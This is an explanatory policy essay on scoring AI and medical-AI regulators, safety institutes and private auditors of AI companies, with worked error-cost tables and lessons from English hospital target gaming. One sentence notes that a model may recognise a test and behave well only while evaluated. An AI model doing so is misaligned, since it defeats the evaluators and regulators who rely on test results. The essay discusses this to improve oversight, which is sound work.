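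The institute cannot compel a fix, so blaming it for all six of the flaws that remained would be unfair. Staff might also stop reporting problems they expected the company to ignore. The assessor can judge the institute on how many serious flaws it found, how clearly it described them and how much time it left for repairs, and use the repair rate to judge the company and the voluntary system.

The institute is responsible for what it does about the other six. It cannot refuse a release, but it can make sure that those with the power to act know about the problems, by telling ministers, warning the regulators of affected industries or publishing its concerns. The US thrift supervisor, by contrast, had the power to act on the problems it recorded at IndyMac but did not use it.

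Counting the decisions an institute changed can give it credit for decisions that somebody had already made. The AI Security Institute's letter to the prime minister is a good example. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 29 November, the institute's two directors warned about how fast AI was advancing. The next day Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee and said he wanted the G20 countries to agree on a compact on AI in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

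That may well have been considerable influence, but Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated, so he may already have been planning to raise the subject. An assessor could check by asking for the briefing papers from the weeks before. For company decisions, the developer could record its release plan before testing starts, which would make any later change easy to spot.

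The institute also deserves credit when a good test confirms that a plan was sensible. A target number of changed decisions would push it towards alarming reports, so the assessor should publish the examples and the evidence for each without setting a target.

The share of serious disputes with companies that the institute publishes shows how openly it disagrees with them. This share is harder to manipulate than a count of public disputes, provided that someone else looks for the ones the institute left out. A count would reward quarrelling over small points, and a count of zero might mean that everyone honestly agreed. To look for omissions, a reviewer with security clearance could compare a random sample of the institute's findings with the companies' own assessments of the same models.

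Some disputes should stay partly secret because the details could help an attacker. The institute could still publish the fact that it disagreed with the company, the field concerned and how serious the disagreement was. If the company then stopped sharing its models, the access measure would show it, and Parliament could see from the recorded reason that the company had refused access because the institute spoke openly.

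Once a model is on sale, reproducing the institute's results is the measure that depends least on companies' goodwill. Several other national institutes and independent testers already use the Inspect testing framework, so they could rerun many of the same tests. An outsider should choose which results to repeat, because the institute might offer only those it is surest of. Companies often update their models, so a failed attempt does not always mean that the institute was wrong. Companies would need to keep a copy of the version the institute tested.

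Some of the repeat work should use a different method, because a model that recognises a test and behaves well for one team can do the same when another team repeats it.

**Warnings borne out.** An institute can protect its record by keeping its warnings vague. The directors wrote that they believed AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, but remained "highly uncertain". That is an honest way to brief a prime minister, but no later event could prove them wrong. They could add a few checkable warnings, such as a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 a model anyone can download will complete a particular simulated attack without help.

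The institute should give a probability and a date for each warning, so that an assessor can score it like any other forecast. The assessor or a committee of MPs should set some of the questions, so that the institute cannot choose only easy ones. If a warning might lead a company to fix the danger, the institute can give one probability with the fix and one without.

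## Putting the scorecard together and choosing who keeps it

Somebody has to combine these measures into an overall judgement. The measures often conflict, so the judgement depends on how much weight each one gets and who sets the weights.

### Three regulators, one hundred applications

Suppose three regulators each decide the same 100 applications for medical AI software. Twenty of the products are unsafe and 80 are safe. At each regulator, 90% of approved applicants and 30% of refused ones are satisfied with the service.

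| | Regulator A | Regulator B | Regulator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products approved | 95 | 78 | 40 |
| Unsafe products approved | 17 | 4 | 1 |
| Safe products refused | 2 | 6 | 41 |
| Satisfied applicants | 87% | 77% | 54% |
| Detection rate | 15% | 80% | 95% |
| Share of safe products refused | 2.5% | 7.5% | 51% |
| Total loss | 155 | 42 | 50 |

In the last row, each false approval counts as 9 and each false refusal as 1, the same weights as in the approval rule. Regulator A's total loss is therefore 17 × 9 + 2 = 155.

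A has the most satisfied applicants and does the most damage. It does worse than a regulator that refused every application, which would lose only 80. If satisfaction were calculated at a fixed approval rate of 50%, all three would score 60%, because they treat their applicants equally well. C has the highest detection rate, although it kept half the safe products from patients.

C's detection rate also makes it look better than it is, because it counts every refusal of an unsafe product as a discovery. A regulator that refused 60 applications at random would stop 12 of the 20 unsafe products on average. To measure how well a regulator tells good products from bad, the assessor can subtract the share of safe products it refused from the share of unsafe ones it refused. The result is 12.5 percentage points for A, 72.5 for B, 44 for C and, on average, zero for the regulator that refuses at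 random. Peltzman's complaint about US drug regulation after 1962 was, in effect, that the additional refusals would have scored close to zero.

### How the ranking depends on the cost of each error

If a false approval is r times as bad as a false refusal, A's total loss is 17r + 2, B's is 4r + 6 and C's is r + 41. The table adds two simple policies for comparison.

| Cost ratio (r) | A | B | C | Approve everything | Refuse everything |
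|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 41.2 | 4 | 80 |
| 1 | 19 | 10 | 42 | 20 | 80 |
| 9 | 155 | 42 | 50 | 180 | 80 |
| 20 | 342 | 86 | 61 | 400 | 80 |

B is the best of the three regulators at any ratio between about 0.3 and 11.7. C is best above that range, and A is best below it. But A beats the policy of approving everything only when the ratio is above 0.67, so whenever A is the best of the three, the public would be better off with no review.

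An assessor should publish these crossover points, because they show which disagreements about the ratio would change the choice. If one politician favoured a ratio of 5 and another favoured 10, both would choose B. If one of them favoured 15 instead, they would disagree about whether B or C was better, but neither would choose A.

At a ratio of 9, B would have lost 51 and fallen behind C if it had approved one more unsafe product. Real assessors estimate error counts from samples, so they should call B and C too close to separate and say with confidence only that A is the worst.

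The legislature, or a minister acting with its authority, should set the ratio and publish it before anyone knows the results. Doctors and economists can estimate how much harm a missed tumour does, but how much risk patients should bear is a political choice. A regulator that set its own ratio could choose one that made it look good, and an assessor who set it after seeing the results could decide who scored best. British law already partly separates these roles. The National Audit Office may examine how effectively a public body uses its resources but may not question the merits of the underlying policy.

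The ratio should differ between products. X-ray software that works alone does more harm when it misses a tumour than software whose results a radiologist always checks. For an AI model that might help cause a catastrophe, one false approval could outweigh every other entry, and the total loss would depend almost entirely on a guess about that entry. A maximum acceptable risk would be more useful for such a model than a ratio.

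### The order of the pages

A busy minister may read only the beginning of a scorecard, so the regulator's legal purpose and its errors should come before its service. The next table shows what Regulator B's scorecard might contain. Figures not taken from the example above are invented.

| Page | Entry for Regulator B | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purpose | Keep unsafe products from patients and let safe ones through, with a cost ratio of 9 | The legislature or a minister |
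| Both kinds of error | Approved 4 of 20 unsafe products and refused 6 of 80 safe ones | Independent experts who re-examine a random sample |
| Detection | Found 14 of 20 planted flaws | The assessor, through seeded tests |
| Action on findings | Companies fixed 9 of 12 serious faults within 90 days, and one remains open after 14 months | A register of faults, with retests |
| Long-run outcomes | 6% of products recalled within three years, and 15 missed tumours per million scans | A recall database and hospital studies |
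| Service (separate) | Half of decisions made within 120 days, and 60% satisfaction at a fixed approval rate | Case records and an outside survey company |

The pages on errors and detection overlap but can give different results. B might refuse a flawed cancer detector because the company forgot to enclose a form, without noticing that the software misses tumours. The refusal would be correct, so it would count as a success on the error page, but B would not have detected the flaw and might approve the same software once the form arrived. The page on action covers the opposite failure, in which examiners find a problem and leave it alone, as the US thrift supervisor did.

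The assessor should not average the pages into one grade. If B's detection rate fell from 80% to 60% while satisfaction rose from 60% to 80%, the average would stay at 70% even though the regulator had become more dangerous. The assessor should count faster service as an improvement only if results on the earlier pages have not got worse.

The service page can draw on existing material. Starling Insights' *How Regulators Are Measuring Their Own Performance* (2026) describes the deadlines that several regulators publish. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority decided 99% of applications within the legal limits. Canada's banking regulator has a public dashboard that shows where each participating applicant stands in the queue, but applicants who withdraw may disappear from it. An assessor would want the service page to include those withdrawals.

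Some deadlines also belong on the page about errors, because missing one can result in a false approval as well as poor service. If Australia's competition regulator misses the legal deadline for reviewing a merger, the merger counts as approved, though some rules can pause the deadline. The regulator decided 91% of recent cases within 20 working days.

### Scoring the rules instead of the results

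Comparisons between countries usually cover only the first page. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, August 2026) sets out a method for scoring the AI policies of China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU. The method uses all of each one's official laws, strategies and guidance as they stood on a fixed date, because comparing only the best-known laws could hide gaps elsewhere.

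The criteria cover whether the rules address serious AI risks, whether the responsible institutions can carry them out, which stages of an AI system's life the rules apply to, and what protection they give people affected by AI. A separate part of the assessment covers public benefit and responsible innovation. Each score cites the exact provision that supports it, so critics can check the provision and dispute the score.

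Prabhakar and colleagues say they evaluate what a country's policies provide on paper and do not estimate enforcement or outcomes. If regulators A, B and C all worked under the same law with the same powers and staff, the framework would give their countries the same score, even though A approved 17 unsafe products and C approved one.

The framework is still useful to someone judging a regulator. If a country relies on voluntary guidance, its regulator may find every fault but have no power to make companies fix them, and the assessor should then blame the law rather than the regulator. Japan's 2025 AI law, for example, relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure instead of penalties for companies. The framework also includes a list of the evidence the assessors looked for and could not find, and a regulator's scorecard should include one too.

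### What an assessor can know after one, three and ten years

The evidence for the scorecard arrives at very different speeds. The next table shows how long each kind takes, counted from the end of the year in which the regulator made its decisions, so that a new head does not get the blame or credit for a predecessor's approvals.

| Time elapsed | What the assessor can know | What is still missing |
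|---|---|---|
| One year | Service, re-examined files, seeded tests, first-year recalls and whether companies fixed the faults found so far | Most of the harm from approved products |
| Three years | Recalls within three years, the accuracy of two-year forecasts and any change in the detection rate | Slow harms, and faults that nobody has looked for |
| Ten years | Five-year results for six years' approvals, cancer registry data and how refused products performed abroad | Whether the regulator made a disaster less likely |

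Ten years is too short for the last of these. With the yearly disaster risks assumed earlier, ten years without a disaster would raise confidence that oversight was good from 50% to only 63%.

The one-year evidence deserves more weight for AI than it would for medicines. A drug approved today may be on sale unchanged in ten years, but companies replace AI models within months, and examiners will have changed their methods too. A ten-year verdict may therefore describe a kind of review that no longer exists, but it is still useful for checking whether the one-year measures were any good. If products from years with high detection rates later cause less harm, assessors can trust the detection rate more.

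### Who should keep the scorecard

In the UK, ministers now judge regulators in performance reviews. Ministers also set the growth goals, so they are partly judging whether regulators followed ministerial instructions. The table lists the main alternatives.

| Assessor | Who appoints it | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit office | In the UK, the monarch appoints its head after a vote in the House of Commons | Parliament | Few AI specialists |
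| Inspector general of a large US department | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress, through the department's budget | The president can dismiss them |
| Legislative committee | The legislature | The legislature | Little time, and party loyalty |
| Foreign peers | An international body or partner regulators, with the country's agreement | Usually their own governments or the body's members | They may go easy on each other |
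| Private auditor | Whoever signs the contract | Usually the same client | It wants the next contract |

An audit office is the best keeper for most of the scorecard. It doesn't depend on the regulator or its ministry for money, it can demand documents, and it will probably still exist in ten years. The National Audit Office's report on growth shows that it can examine too much caution as well as too little. An audit office can also hire doctors and AI engineers to re-examine cases, as long as the regulator doesn't choose them.

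Audit offices may also be biased, because a report on a deadly product that the regulator approved will attract far more attention than one on a good product that it refused. An ambitious auditor may therefore push regulators to be too strict. Auditors would reduce this bias by sampling refusals as thoroughly as approvals, and they should publish both results together.

Inspectors general know their agencies better and are well placed to investigate particular failures, such as the missed inspections at Southwest or the collapse of a bank. They are a less secure choice for keeping a ten-year record, because a president can dismiss them, as President Trump did to about 17 at once in January 2025.

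A legislative committee can set the regulator's purpose, question its head in public and change the law, but its members cannot spend months rereading files. The committee should receive the scorecard and act on it. Foreign regulators understand the files and could re-examine a sample every few years, and each would learn from the others' methods. But a regulator that expects its neighbour to review it next year has a reason to soften its criticism. One way to reduce this is to have each foreign regulator report its own findings to the audit office instead of agreeing on a joint verdict. Governments may also refuse to share secrets about advanced AI, even with allies.

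### Private auditors of AI companies

Private auditors will soon inspect the largest AI companies. Regulators and safety institutes may come to rely on the auditors' reports, so anyone who assesses those public bodies will need to know whether the auditors are lenient.

In the US, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to assess it, and have a committee of independent directors receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

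The six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have since agreed to hire the outside auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. All six companies could therefore meet the December deadline by signing contracts, and a count of companies with an auditor could reach six out of six before anyone had tested their controls.

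Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0538*). The law is the first of its kind in the US and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a wider shift from asking companies to describe their safety processes to asking them to show that those processes work, and compares the audits with those the EU requires under its Digital Services Act.

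The Illinois law has some good protections. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must describe any material departure from the law, assess the company's internal controls, explain its methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A company that fails to have an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation, at most 0.2% of its annual revenue.

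But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment there. An auditor with three AI clients would lose about a third of its AI income if one left after a harsh report, even if no contract linked its pay to the verdict. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers often lack audit experience. A shortage of auditors could make them harder to replace and therefore bolder, but each client would still matter a great deal to them because there are only a handful of large ones in the world.

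An honest auditor can also approve a company with weak standards. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the Illinois audits check whether companies comply with their own safety frameworks. If a company promises to run two safety tests and runs both, it passes, even if a careful company would have run 20. Someone other than the auditor has to judge whether the promises are good enough.

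Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, which they recommend as the near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more private information and examines the whole company. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. Every published audit should state its level, because a clean report at the first level does little to rule out a hidden problem. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change, since a model update can make a report misleading within days.

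### Checking the auditors

The Illinois law's audit provisions do not create a body to license or inspect auditors. A bipartisan discussion draft of a federal "Great American AI Act", described by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large AI developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit body modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of US public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards.

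Such a body could use the methods that work for regulators, but it would have very little data. Six companies audited once a year would produce 30 audits in five years, too few to rank auditors reliably by how often they report a problem. Repeating parts of the same audit would reveal more. A second team could examine one randomly chosen control at each company, without seeing the first auditor's conclusion, and report any serious weakness the first auditor missed.

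The overseer could also run a seeded test. With the consent of a company's board committee, it could remove the record of one required safety test from a file and see whether the auditor noticed. The committee would restore the record once the audit ended. As in other seeded tests, some files should have nothing missing.

For these checks, the overseer needs to see the auditor's working papers and the full report. The Illinois law entitles state officials to a redacted version of the report. It protects working papers from public records requests if officials obtain them, but its audit provisions do not entitle officials to demand them. The company may also restrict the auditor from copying documents or taking notes, which protects its secrets but makes the auditor's work harder to check. The overseer could read the papers on the company's premises under the same restrictions.

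If a regulator accepts a private audit in place of its own examination, its scorecard should count the auditor's mistakes as the regulator's. Otherwise the regulator could improve its record by handing difficult cases to auditors.

### How English hospitals met their targets

Any scorecard that affects people's careers will tempt them to improve the figures instead of the work. Between 2001 and 2005 the government publicly rated all National Health Service trusts in England, the bodies that run hospitals and ambulance services, from zero to three stars. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this naming and shaming. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes a system of targets combined with "an element of terror". The system relied on the assumptions that the measured part of a service could stand for the whole and that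 gaming did not matter.

Both assumptions failed in places. Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours, and some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target. Ambulance services had eight minutes to reach the most urgent calls, and some altered their recorded times. An eye hospital in Bristol met its targets for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, and some existing patients lost part of their sight.

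Hood (2006), in *Gaming in targetworld*, drew on documents and interviews with senior officials and found three classic kinds of gaming in British public services. Each could affect an AI regulator:

- If this year's result becomes next year's minimum, managers hold back. A regulator that could find 85% of planted flaws might prefer to find 80%.
- If only a threshold counts, performance gathers around it. A regulator with a 90-day deadline has no reason to decide an easy case in 20 days.
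- If only some work counts, people neglect the rest, as the eye hospital did. A regulator might examine new products carefully and ignore complaints about old ones.

### Making the scorecard harder to game

One remedy is for the assessor to publish a list of 20 measures and, after the year has ended, draw five by lot for a thorough outside check. A regulator that had polished one measure and neglected the other 19 would have only a one in four chance of that measure being drawn. This is fair to the regulator because it knows all 20 measures in advance. Only the draw and the details of the seeded tests need to stay secret.

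The regulator should also publish its raw data. For each application, it would list the date the application arrived, every pause in the review clock, the decision or withdrawal, the reasons and any later recall. Outsiders could then look for a cluster of decisions just before a deadline or a sudden rise in withdrawals, without relying on the regulator's choice of statistics. Companies can legitimately want to keep unreleased products secret, so the regulator could delay publishing some entries for a few months.

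The last remedy is to avoid tying anyone's pay or budget automatically to a score. If a regulator loses money whenever its detection rate is below 80%, its managers will argue about definitions. Suppose it finds 15 of 20 serious flaws, or 75%. If it persuades the assessor that two of the flaws it missed were minor, the rate becomes 15 out of 18, or 83%, and it keeps the money. If its budget is cut, the cut may fall on the examiners it needs to find more flaws.

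### Will anyone act on a score without a reward?

One objection is that officials ignore measures that have no consequences, and the English targets support it. The journalist and historian Nicholas Timmins, quoted by the LSE, had "no doubt" that targets and terror worked, because managers concentrated on waiting times and these fell "sharply and steadily". Some of the recorded improvement came from gaming, but probably not all of it, and shorter waits benefited patients.

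This is a serious problem for a scorecard without rewards, and publicity may not be enough to solve it. New Zealand's Regulatory Standards Board, for example, can publish critical findings about legislation but cannot make the government change anything, according to Starling Insights.

Waiting times are also easier for outsiders to check than most of the measures here. A patient notices a long wait and can contradict a false record, but nobody notices a flaw that an examiner missed. Strong incentives are safer when they are tied to figures that outsiders can check, so a legislature that wants them should start with results that independent experts produce, such as those from seeded tests.

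Some consequences can be automatic without rewarding a high score. The law could require the regulator to publish its data on a fixed date, reply to each serious finding within 60 days and appear before a committee if the same weakness appears two years in a row. Missing any of these duties could carry a penalty, because compliance is easy to check. After hearing the regulator's explanation, the committee could decide whether the regulator needs a new head, more money or a different law.
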